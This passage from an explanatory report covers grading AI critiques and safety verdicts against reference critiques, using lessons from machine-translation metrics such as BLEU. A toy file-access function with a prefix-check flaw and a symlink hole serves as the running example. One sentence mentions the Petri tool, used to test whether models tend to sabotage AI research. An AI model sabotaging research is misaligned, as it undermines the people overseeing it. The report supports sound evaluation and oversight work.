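# Grading AI critiques against references, and the penalty for sound judgments that differ from them

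## Critiques, safety judgments and three ways to grade them

A critique is a text that points out flaws in a piece of work, such as a program, a scientific paper or an answer to a question. A safety judgment is a verdict, with or without reasons, on whether an output or action breaks a safety standard. Language models now write both in large numbers, and the people who rely on them need to know how good they are. A common method is to score each critique or verdict by how well it agrees with a reference, which is a critique, list of flaws or label fixed in advance as the standard. This works badly when the critic (the person or model under test) is right about something the reference leaves out, a concern that goes back to research on machine translation.

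In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the critic receives a question and an answer and writes a comment on the answer. The comment counts as helpful if it points out a legitimate shortcoming. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

Most critiques make several criticisms, so graders first split them into points. A point is a criticism of one specific aspect of the work, and graders match and score critiques point by point. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) examined human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and counted an average of 8.8 points per review.

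Here is a flawed function to criticise. It should open a file for the user but refuse any file outside the directory `/safedir`. It is based on a task that *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used to illustrate CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code.

```python
import os

def open_safely(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
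        return open(full_path)
    return None
```

The function checks only the first characters of the path, so it opens `/safedir_old/keys.txt`, which begins with `/safedir` but is in a neighbouring directory. The second hole involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. A link inside `/safedir` can lead anywhere on the machine, and the function doesn't check its destination. CriticGPT raised both problems in one comment, which a grader would count as two points. A third criticism, that a user can get out of the directory with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, sounds just as plausible but is false, because `abspath` reduces that path to `/etc/passwd`, which fails the check.

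A safety judgment on the same function would be just "unsafe", under the rule that it must open nothing outside `/safedir`. More often, safety judgments are about a user's request or a model's behaviour. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a language model receives a request and a written safety policy and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The right answer depends heavily on the policy, since a description of drug use may be acceptable in a tool for journalists and forbidden in a general chatbot.

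A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Judges grade critiques, and they also issue many of the safety judgments that need grading. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) notes that benchmarks for AI agents already treat judges' verdicts as stand-ins for the truth.

### Why people want AI critics

The plainest reason to use AI reviewers is the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of code changes with AI. Output doubled in ten months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to review, and the human review that remained was increasingly approval without comment. Anthropic had the same bottleneck. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company put a team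 of AI agents on nearly every change, and the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Scientific publishing is also short of reviewers, and Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 of its main-track submissions.

The behaviour of AI models is even harder to check by hand. The Decoder reported Anthropic's reasoning that this behaviour is far too complex and varied for researchers to test manually. Anthropic responded with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model puts the model under test through simulated situations. Judges then score each conversation and pass the most concerning ones to people. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

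Some work is also too difficult for its human checkers, however much time they have. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model useful feedback on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Saunders and colleagues hope to address it by using the fact that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In the file function, for example, a reader may well not think of symbolic links, but once somebody mentions them, a one-minute test shows whether they cause a bug. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) extends the idea to supervisors weaker than the model they supervise, who may be unable to solve a problem but still able to say something that helps the stronger model revise its answer.

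Critics also make mistakes, so their critiques need to be graded. They can hallucinate problems, according to the summary of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and a confident false alarm about `..` can waste someone's afternoon.

### What the grade is for

One use of a grade is to compare critics. A benchmark has many models critique the same flawed work, scores the critiques and ranks the models. A developer then picks a model from the top of the list.

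The other use is training. McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of each piece of code and had contractors rate them. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the ratings, and adjusted the critic to write critiques that this second model would score highly. For most of this data, the contractors already knew of a bug in the code because they had planted it themselves. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automated the grading and used the score directly as the reward for a model that reviews scientific papers.

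A grading error does more damage in training than in a comparison. Suppose the reference for the file function mentions only the neighbouring directory, and a critic reports only the symbolic link. In a comparison, the critic loses one mark that it deserved. In training, the low score makes the critic less likely to comment on symbolic links when it next reads similar code. If the people who write references tend to overlook such links, the same penalty recurs across the training set, and the critic learns to overlook them too.

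### Precision, recall and F1

Most grading in this field uses three numbers. Precision is the share of the critic's points that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference's points that the critic made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct points in the critique}}{\text{all points in the critique}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference points that the critique also makes}}{\text{all points in the reference}}$$

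$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision and recall trade off against each other. McAleese and colleagues observed that longer critiques catch more problems but also tend to contain more false or trivial points. The right balance depends on the user. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave up some recall in its deployed code reviewer, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy tool.

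The word "correct" in these formulas can mean different things. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, check whether each statement in a critique is factual, and Ryu and colleagues likewise assess each point against the paper under review. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead scores the generated critique by its similarity to human critiques, so a point counts only if it matches one of theirs. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses F1 agreement with human critiques to measure quality. In this report, "apparent precision" means the share of a critic's points that match the reference, whether or not the other points are true. The "matcher" is the person or model that decides whether two points make the same criticism.

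The two can differ widely. A critic might make all three criticisms of the file function, the two true ones and the false one about `..`, while the reference lists only the neighbouring directory. Recall is then 1 out of 1. Precision is 2/3, since two of the three points are true, and F1 is 0.8. Apparent precision is only 1/3, which lowers F1 to 0.5. The whole difference comes from one true point that the reference lacks.

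### Three grading schemes

Single-reference grading scores a critique by its agreement with one reference. If the reference is one reviewer's note about the neighbouring directory problem, a critic that reports the same problem gets full marks. A critic that reports only the symbolic link gets zero, as does one that reports only the false problem with `..`. In *CRITICEVAL* (2024), a benchmark of critique ability, a GPT-4 judge reads each critique alongside a human-checked reference critique and scores it from 1 to 10, where the reference counts as an 8. The reference can also be a planted error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the judge decides whether a reviewer's comment identifies the error that the experimenters inserted into a paper.

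Multi-reference grading uses several references. Suppose a second reviewer noticed only the symbolic link. If the grader merges the two lists, a critic that reports only the link has an apparent precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, similarly measures recall against a pooled set of flaws. The grader can instead compare the critic with each reviewer separately and keep the best match, which gives this critic full marks. For verdicts, the grader can also use the distribution of answers. If seven of ten reviewers call the function unfit for release and three would accept it, a verdict of "unfit" might score 0.7 and a verdict of "fit" 0.3. Adding reviewers makes an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out. Neither reviewer here mentioned that a refused request returns `None` with no error message, so a critic that raises this minor but true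 point still gets no credit.

Reference-free grading works from the code itself, or from what the critique leads to, with no prepared critique or label. A grader can put a link to an outside file into `/safedir`, call the function and see whether the file opens. A judge can read the code and decide whether the critic's point is true. Someone can also revise the function on the critic's advice and test whether the new version is secure. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of this last method for mathematics and multiple-choice problems. The model under test writes a critique of a solution and then a corrected solution, and the critique gets credit if the correction is right. They chose this method because the problems have known answers, whereas critiques have no single correct wording or content.

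The scheme also has drawbacks. A judge that lacks information about what `abspath` does may accept the false point about `..`. Without a list of known flaws, a grader also has no denominator for recall, so it can verify that a critic's one point is true but cannot measure how much the critic missed. Perhaps for this reason, some graders combine the schemes. Ryu and colleagues estimate precision from the paper under review and recall from a set of reference points.

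### What a good grade rewards

A grading scheme rewards correct oversight if a critic that reports real flaws, or gives a defensible verdict, scores above one that does not. Only the order of the scores matters, so a scheme that scores every critic too low can still meet this condition.

"Real" here means meeting the task's stated standard, which is often stricter than truth. Ryu and colleagues count a point only if it also raises at least a moderate concern about a paper's main claims or central evidence. Trębacz and colleagues note that a comment about a typo in someone's personal research notebook can be accurate but not worth the interruption. A critique or verdict is valid but divergent if it meets its task's standard but is missing from the reference or conflicts with it.

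*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI reviewers often measure fluency, general helpfulness or overlap with human reviews, without showing whether the reviewer found the problems that matter. A correct verdict is also weak evidence that the reviewer found them. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can correctly predict that a solution is wrong without offering a useful analysis of why, just as a reader could call the file function unsafe on a hunch.

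A reference records what somebody noticed or decided, which may be less than what is true. Sun and colleagues define a reference critique as an ideal one, accurate and thorough, but real references come from reviewers who stopped after the first serious bug or raters who had to choose between two options. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) calls code review "one-to-many" because a single change can have several faults and a sound review may pick any of them. McAleese and colleagues report that their critics identified hundreds of errors even in training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Yet *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) counts every AI comment that matches no human concern among its "false alarms". Grading this way most penalizes the critics that find the most real problems people missed. Trębacz and colleagues also use a test set that holds only issues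 people had already identified, but they concede that it cannot show whether a new finding is correct without further human work.

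## What machine translation learned about references

Machine translation researchers faced this problem long before anyone asked a language model for a critique. A sentence has many good translations, but researchers have usually graded a translation system by comparing its output with one human translation written in advance. They have spent more than twenty years studying how this affects the grades.

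### How BLEU scores a translation

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues published BLEU in 2002, and it became the field's dominant metric. BLEU calculates the share of a translation's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. It does this separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, then combines the four shares in a geometric mean. A system could inflate these shares by writing only the few words most likely to match, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of output shorter than the reference.

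$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4} \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of matching n-grams, $c$ is the length of the translation, and $r$ is the length of the reference. A word that the translation repeats counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

*A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. The reference is "This did not bother anybody." The output "Nobody was bothered by this." is just as good a translation but shares almost no words with the reference. The table compares this output with two other possible ones, and the full stop counts as a word.

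| Output | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This did not bother anyone. | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 54 |
| Nobody was bothered by this. | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 |
| This did not bother everybody. | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 54 |

The first two outputs are good, but they score 54 and 0. The third also scores 54, although it wrongly suggests that some people were bothered. Researchers who score single sentences usually use smoothing to avoid zeros, which would raise the second output's score to about 8. More often, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set, so that bad luck on one sentence matters less. This doesn't help a system whose phrasing regularly differs from the reference, because it loses a little on every sentence.

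Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to take several references, to allow for "legitimate differences in word choice and word order". An n-gram counts if it appears in any of them. Adding "Nobody was bothered by this." as a second reference raises the second output's score from 0 to 100. But translators are expensive, and as Bawden and colleagues point out, most evaluations have used only one reference.

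### How many good translations a sentence has

If the remedy is to collect more references, we need to know how many are enough. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the possible translations of a sentence, using a tool in which an annotator lists the ways to translate each phrase and then the ways to combine them. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano", an annotator would enter "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government", and then insert that list into "the Italian ..." and "the ... of Italy". Because the options multiply, a sentence with ten phrases and ten wordings for each already has ten billion versions.

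The annotators translated 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. A single annotator produced a median of 1.5 million English versions per Arabic sentence and 5.2 million per Chinese sentence. When Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' work, the medians rose to 21 billion and 26 billion.

Some of those versions are bad English. The researchers showed three English speakers the versions closest to real human and machine translations, and at least one of the three accepted 90% as grammatical. The collections were also incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu often couldn't find translations in them that professionals had written independently. The nearest version differed by an average of 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, though about half of the edits were small, such as "that" for "this".

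Dreyer and Marcu believed that BLEU's arithmetic was sound and that it failed only because it had too few references. Their own metric, HyTER, counts the edits needed to turn an output into the nearest of billions of reference translations. Unlike BLEU, it ranked five translation systems in the same order as human judges did. But they estimated that building a good collection of references takes two or three annotators and 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, so a test set of 2,000 sentences would take at least 8,000 hours.

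### Better references against more references

The best-known study of cheaper remedies is *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020). It starts from the observation that human translators tend to follow the word order of the original and choose predictable words, a style known as translationese. Scoring against a reference in translationese gives extra credit to systems that write the same way.

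They used the 2019 English-to-German task from the yearly competition run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. They paid professionals for a second translation of the 1,997 test sentences, then asked other linguists to paraphrase both sets of translations. The linguists changed very little in a first trial, so the researchers told them to paraphrase "as much as possible". For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the standard German reference keeps the English order, while one of the paraphrases says that the problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells.

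They then scored the 22 competing systems with BLEU against each set of references and compared each ranking with the one from human ratings. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| References | Human rating of the references (0–100) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
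| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means that roughly 24 of the 231 pairs among the 22 systems are in the wrong order, instead of 32. The gain was larger among the best systems, where the standard reference worked worst. On the 2018 data, paraphrasing raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

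Two results in the table went against common belief. People rated the paraphrases as slightly worse translations, but the paraphrases made better references. Using several references at once also worked no better than using one good one. Freitag and colleagues explain that two ordinary translations probably share the same habits, so the second adds little. Adding paraphrases to ordinary translations also changed little, because most of the n-grams that matched a paraphrase had already matched a standard reference. Choosing the better-rated of the two translations for each sentence did help, giving a tau of 0.78.

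The matching n-grams show what BLEU was rewarding. For the winning system, the 4-gram that most often matched the standard references was the German for ", he said." With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches included "7.5 magnitude earthquake" and "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry the content of the news.

A test on three further systems shows the damage most clearly. Human raters gave 84.5 to a plain system and 86.1 and 87.8 to two systems that used extra German text to sound more natural. Their BLEU scores with the standard reference were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, so the system that humans rated lowest came first. With the paraphrased reference, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the human ranking. The researchers wondered whether the field had discarded methods that improved translation.

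A follow-up paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the choice of references can affect which system developers build. It compares two systems built from the same components, with every setting chosen by BLEU. Standard references were used for one system and paraphrased references for the other. When both were scored on standard references, the system developed with paraphrased references got 39.8 against 45.0, a gap that would normally have led developers to reject it. Yet professional linguists rated it 4.72 on a six-point quality scale, against 4.27 for the other system, and preferred its fluency in 64% of comparisons against 27%. One of the settings was whether to combine the predictions of four models. Combining them raised the standard score by 1.9 points and lowered the paraphrased score by 0.3,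 perhaps because it favors average, predictable wording. No model was trained directly on BLEU, so the references affected the systems through the developers' choices.

Paying linguists to rewrite a test set is still costly, and Bawden and colleagues asked whether a paraphrasing model could do it instead. They added up to twenty automatic paraphrases per reference for the 2019 into-English translation tasks. Five paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings by about 0.02 on average, while the best metrics in that year's competition had correlations 0.08 higher than BLEU's. Most of the gain came from the first paraphrase, and using more than five gave no further improvement.

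They also found out why the gains were so small. In comparisons between pairs of translations of one sentence, the paraphrases corrected up to 9.6% of BLEU's decisions but made almost as many correct decisions wrong. Even paraphrases written by people corrected 8.3% and spoiled 6.5%. An extra reference can raise the score of any translation that shares its words, whether the translation is good or bad. In the example above, "Somebody was bothered by this." scores 0 against the original reference. It scores 76 when "Nobody was bothered by this." is added as a second reference, although the two sentences have opposite meanings.

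### Whether references sway human raters

A person should be able to see that "Nobody was bothered by this" and "This did not bother anybody" mean the same thing. Many evaluations relied on this ability because it let raters compare an output with a reference without knowing the source language. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested the assumption on 100 machine translations from Chinese. They divided twenty raters into four groups and gave each group a different professional reference. The raters then judged how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

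The group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One output read "But all this is beyond the control of you." The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control." gave it an average of 3.4, and the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself." gave it 2.0. Raters who had the same reference also agreed with each other slightly more. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases human raters and recommended that raters compare the output with the source text instead.

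Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed with the earlier paper. It had computed its confidence intervals wrongly, and once they were corrected, the difference in agreement was no longer significant. The gap of 0.76 between the group averages was also weak evidence, because the averages of individual raters within a single group, who all had the same reference, differed by as much as 0.97. With five raters to a group, a few strict ones could account for the whole gap. Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment with crowd workers and again found no significant evidence of bias.

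Some human raters may well mark down unfamiliar phrasing, and the example about control looks like an instance, but nobody has shown that this happens reliably. The evidence that references distort automatic scores is much stronger.

### When the reference is worse than the translation

All of this work assumed that the reference was at least a good translation, which was reasonable while machines were clearly worse than professionals. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined whether this assumption still holds, using WMT evaluations in which experts mark every error in a translation and grade its severity. The experts also annotate the human reference, so it is ranked alongside the competing systems.

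The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, the Japanese-to-Chinese reference ranked second of 15, the English-to-Spanish reference eighth of 15, and the two English-to-German references sixth and ninth of 19. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. These percentages are less informative than the rankings because they include minor errors. The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference ranked first even though 86% of its segments had errors.

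Kim and colleagues then tested what errors in a reference do to a metric. They took 705 segments for each of three language pairs, from English into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the references in seven ways:

- typing errors
- fragments left in the source language
- a translation into some other language
- a neighbouring sentence in place of the right one
- an extra sentence
- an added or removed negation
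- a swapped name

In the last of these, for example, "Vicente Siso's painting" became "Pablo Picasso's painting". Native speakers who compared the clean and damaged versions preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time. The researchers then scored the same machine translation twice, once against the clean reference and once against the damaged one. A metric fails on a segment if the damaged reference produces the higher score.

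Most kinds of damage caused few failures, but swapped names caused many. chrF, which counts matching runs of characters much as BLEU counts words, gave the higher score to the damaged version in 98% of segments. The two strongest metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, which are neural networks trained on human ratings, failed on 27% and 23% of segments. Their failure rates rose to 38% and 30% when the fewest names were swapped. Real references resemble that case, since 87% of the segments with a name error have only one. When the researchers ranked nine translation systems against the damaged references, chrF reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, and the two neural metrics reversed 1 to 3.

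The chrF result calls for some caution because the changed names alone can hardly explain it. Scores rose by an average of 43 points, but a changed name should normally remove matches. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its versions may have stylistic regularities. Those versions may have resembled machine translation more closely than the human originals did. The failures of the neural metrics are smaller and easier to believe, but the same doubt applies to them.

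A second test avoids the problem by using naturally occurring errors. The 2024 English-to-German data has two human references. Kim and colleagues treated one as a translation, kept the 288 segments in which the experts had found no error in it, and scored it against the other. chrF correlated weakly with the experts' ratings (0.14) when the other reference was also free of errors, but negatively (−0.16) when it contained errors. MetricX barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. xCOMET dropped from 0.32 to 0.25, but a related metric that never uses a reference dropped just as far, so those segments were probably harder to score regardless of the reference. The test covers only one language pair and one set of translations, and it supports the claim much better for chrF than for the neural metrics.

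The neural metrics receive the source sentence as well as the reference, so they could in principle detect a wrong name. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, offer a reason why they often don't. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example. For COMET, a widely used metric of this kind, a wrong source lowered the average German-to-English score from 0.89 to 0.85, and a wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. Across the language pairs, the reference had more than ten times the effect of the source, even though a translation has to be faithful to the source. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which "his" is ambiguous. The translator who writes the reference may have to choose one reading, and a metric that relies on that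 reference will then give a lower score to a translation that uses the other.

### What happens without references

Quality estimation metrics, which judge a translation from the source alone, have improved a great deal. But *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that references still help. In that competition, large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older baseline metrics that use a reference beat them at scoring individual segments. A flawed reference evidently still contains information that a strong model doesn't infer without it.

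Ten language pairs in the 2026 competition had no human reference. *In the Blind* describes how Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built pseudo-references, machine translations that serve as references, for those pairs and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Three reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and the first version of the selection program kept the candidate with the best average rank across two of these metrics.

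The researchers then ran a language identifier over the winners, and it flagged 154 documents as in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, which left 145 real errors. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Of the 198 for Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The wrong-language documents were fluent, and several had the best scores of all their candidates. The languages with the most errors each have a neighbour with far more training data.

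Re-ranking the top three candidates by their similarity to each other still left 87 documents in the wrong language, because two Russian texts can be as similar to each other as two Kazakh ones. Adding a penalty to the selection formula removed every flagged document. The program measures each candidate's score in standard deviations from the average for its document, then subtracts up to three if the identifier detects the wrong language, in proportion to the identifier's confidence. The penalty also demoted some correct Indonesian that the identifier had misclassified.

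The wrong-language texts were the most visible sign of a more general weakness in the metrics. Kanojia and colleagues tested the three metrics against human ratings from the year before. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics scored the one people preferred higher only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Among good translations, two of the three had almost no correlation with human scores.

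Even so, the finished pseudo-references worked about as well as a human reference for ranking systems. On the segments that had both, 30 systems were ranked by chrF against each. Agreement with human judges' ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human reference. Small errors in single documents seem to cancel out over a whole test set, but a consistent bias doesn't. GPT-5.5 had supplied 23% of the pseudo-references, and it got the highest chrF score of any system, while human judges placed it eighth.

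### Three lessons for grading critiques

Unlike two sound translations of the same text, two sound critiques can differ in their claims and not just their wording, but three lessons from machine translation still apply.

Scoring against a reference penalizes even good work when it departs from the habits of the people who wrote the reference. Adding a second reference by people with the same habits does little to reduce the penalty, just as a second code reviewer who looks for the same bugs as the first would catch few new ones.

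Errors in a reference also distort the grades. If an expert's list for the file function wrongly included the `..` problem, a critic would gain a mark by repeating the mistake and lose one by leaving it out. This matters more as critics improve, because their disagreements with the reference are then more often due to errors in the reference.

Without a reference, a metric can miss errors that a reference would reveal. Even chrF almost always gives a low score when the translation and the reference are in different languages, but the reference-free metrics gave some of their highest scores to Russian translations that should have been in Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues discovered this only because they ran a separate program that checked for one specific fault. A judge that grades critiques without a reference needs similar checks, and somebody has to decide in advance which faults to check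 for.

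## Ways a sound critique can differ from its reference

For a point $p$ and a reference $R$, "valid but divergent" means

$$V(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad M(p, r) = 0 \ \text{ for every point } r \text{ in } R$$

Here $V(p)$ is 1 when the point meets the task's stated standard, and $M(p, r)$ is 1 when the matcher classifies the two points as the same. For a verdict, the second condition is that the verdict differs from the label. $V$ depends on the work and the standard, not on the reference. $M$ depends on the matcher, so a point can look divergent just because the matcher missed a match.

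### Target, criticism and evidence

In their study of reviews of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues divide each point into a target (the part of the paper it is about), a criticism (what is wrong with that part) and evidence (the quotations, code or outside sources that support the criticism). They treat two points as the same when the target and the criticism agree, so their matcher ignores differences in wording and evidence. For example, two reviewers who say that Figure 2 lacks error bars are making the same point, even if they quote different sentences to support it. If one of them instead says that the figure's colours are inaccessible, the two points have the same target but different criticisms.

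The table applies this rule to the file function from earlier. The reference says that the prefix check lets through `/safedir_old/keys.txt`.

| What differs | Example | Same point? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The check doesn't stop at the end of the directory's name." | Yes |
| Evidence | The same complaint, with `/safedir2/a.txt` as the test case | Yes |
| Criticism of the same line | On a computer that ignores capitals in file names, the check refuses `/SafeDir/a.txt`, which is inside the directory | No |
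| The flaw itself | `abspath` doesn't follow symbolic links | No |
| Threshold of severity | A refusal gives no error message, which the reference's author thought too minor to list | No |
| Verdict under a contested standard | After a repair to the prefix check, the critic says "safe" because only administrators can create links, and the label says "unsafe" | No |

A matcher that rejects the critic's point about the symbolic link is working properly, because the reference doesn't contain that point. If the critic deserves credit for it, the credit has to come from something other than matching.

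The scheme doesn't cover how broad a criticism is. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that look for limitations a paper's authors didn't acknowledge. The researchers sorted by hand 100 of the system's points that an AI judge had not matched to anything in the reference. In 40 of them, the system had found a real limitation but described it more narrowly than the reference did. For example, it might name one missing ablation (a test that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes) where the criticism in the reference was that the paper had too few ablations.

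Many of these would probably match under the rule Ryu and colleagues use, which requires a point to make essentially the same criticism as the reference and be at least as specific. A vaguer point doesn't match, so "the path check is weak" would not match the complaint about the neighbouring directory. *VeriPhy* (2026), which tests critics on 149 clips with 304 annotated flaws, adds a partial match for a critic that catches one aspect of a compound flaw.

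### Where the comparison with translation breaks

Two sound critiques of a flawed program may have no content in common, whereas translations of a sentence must all convey its meaning. The program limits what critics can truthfully say about it, but they may choose different flaws to mention. Even among the human reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied, only about a quarter of one reviewer's points reappeared in another's review of the same paper.

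Recognizing paraphrases better therefore helps only when the difference is in wording or evidence, and matchers already handle those differences fairly well. Kim and colleagues tested several matchers on 164 pairs of points with known answers. Two that compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were right on 77% and 80% of pairs, and six language models were right on 89% to 93%. But even a perfect matcher would give no credit to a critic that reports only the symbolic link. In the sample from *Tree-of-Concerns*, a matcher that accepted narrower descriptions could credit the 40 overly specific points. Another 27 points were plausible limitations that no reviewer or later paper had mentioned, so no matcher could credit them.

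Collecting more references also works differently for critiques than for sentences. Dreyer and Marcu's annotators could produce millions of versions of a sentence because anyone who understands a sentence can list other ways to say it. A reviewer who has never thought about symbolic links can't list a flaw that involves them, and recombining the flaws she did notice won't produce it.

### What makes a point valid

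Kim and colleagues asked scientists up to three questions about each point they rated. The first was whether the main point was correct and clearly stated, and raters had to answer no if they had even a slight doubt. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or so minor that the reviewer should have left it out. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. A point is "fully positive" if it is correct, fully significant and well supported.

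Ryu and colleagues call a point "substantive" if it raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim or its central evidence. They also require it to be "sound", which means that its premises are correct according to the paper or to knowledge in the field. Kim and colleagues' standard treats truth similarly but differs on importance and evidence. A suggestion that would greatly improve a paper without threatening its claims can be significant for Kim and colleagues, but it isn't substantive for Ryu and colleagues. A true and serious complaint with no supporting evidence can meet Ryu and colleagues' standard but fail Kim and colleagues' standard.

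They also differ in who does the judging. Kim and colleagues relied on 45 scientists, who rated reviews of papers in their own subfields. Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label about 23,000 points, and three experts independently labelled 226 of them as a check. For overall quality, the model's labels had an average correlation of 0.62 with the experts' labels, which had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. So the model is about as good a judge as another expert, but the experts agreed only moderately.

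Specialists in Kim and colleagues' study had similar trouble. When a second scientist rated 908 of the points, the two agreed about correctness 86% of the time. But most points were correct, so two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. On significance, which had three options, the scientists agreed only 60% of the time, against about 42% by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to uneven proportions of labels. On that scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the scientists agreed fairly well about correctness (0.82) but much less about significance (0.44). By an older measure, Cohen's kappa, agreement was weak on both (0.28 and 0.31). One specialist's opinion that a divergent point is valid should therefore count as evidence, but not as proof.

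### The right verdict for a wrong reason

Suppose a critic calls the file function unsafe because `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets through. The function is unsafe, but that path does not get through. A grader who checks only the verdict gives the critique full marks, while one who checks the reason gives it none.

Ryu and colleagues count a point as unsound if its criticism depends on even one false premise, however good the rest is. Their instructions give the example of a reviewer who writes that something "is never explained" when the paper does explain it, briefly and perhaps unconvincingly.

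A criticism can also be true in general and false of the paper under review. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer objected that a paper on future air quality in China ignored a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The bias is real, but the paper describes a procedure to correct for it, and the expert marked the criticism as factually incorrect.

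When grading is strict, it matters how the grader divides a comment into points. Suppose a comment says that the prefix check lets through both neighbouring directories and paths with `..`, and only one of these claims is true. A grader who treats the comment as one point will fail it for containing a false premise. Splitting it into two points, one valid and one not, more fairly describes what the programmer received.

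### True but trivial

In Ryu and colleagues' dataset, 12,769 points were sound, and just over half of those (6,483) were not substantive. The complaint about the missing error message in the file function is of this sort. It is true, but the missing message doesn't affect whether the function keeps users inside the directory.

*PRISM* handles such points differently. A language model first decides whether a flaw is real, and rejects hallucinations, misunderstandings and unreasonable requests. It then rates each real flaw as critical or minor, and a minor flaw has half the weight of a critical one. A small but real flaw that the reference omits is therefore valid but divergent by *PRISM*'s standard, though it is not what Ryu and colleagues asked for. The same point can be valid under one standard and not the other, even when the facts are not in dispute, because validity depends on how serious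 a flaw must be to count.

### Correct under a different specification

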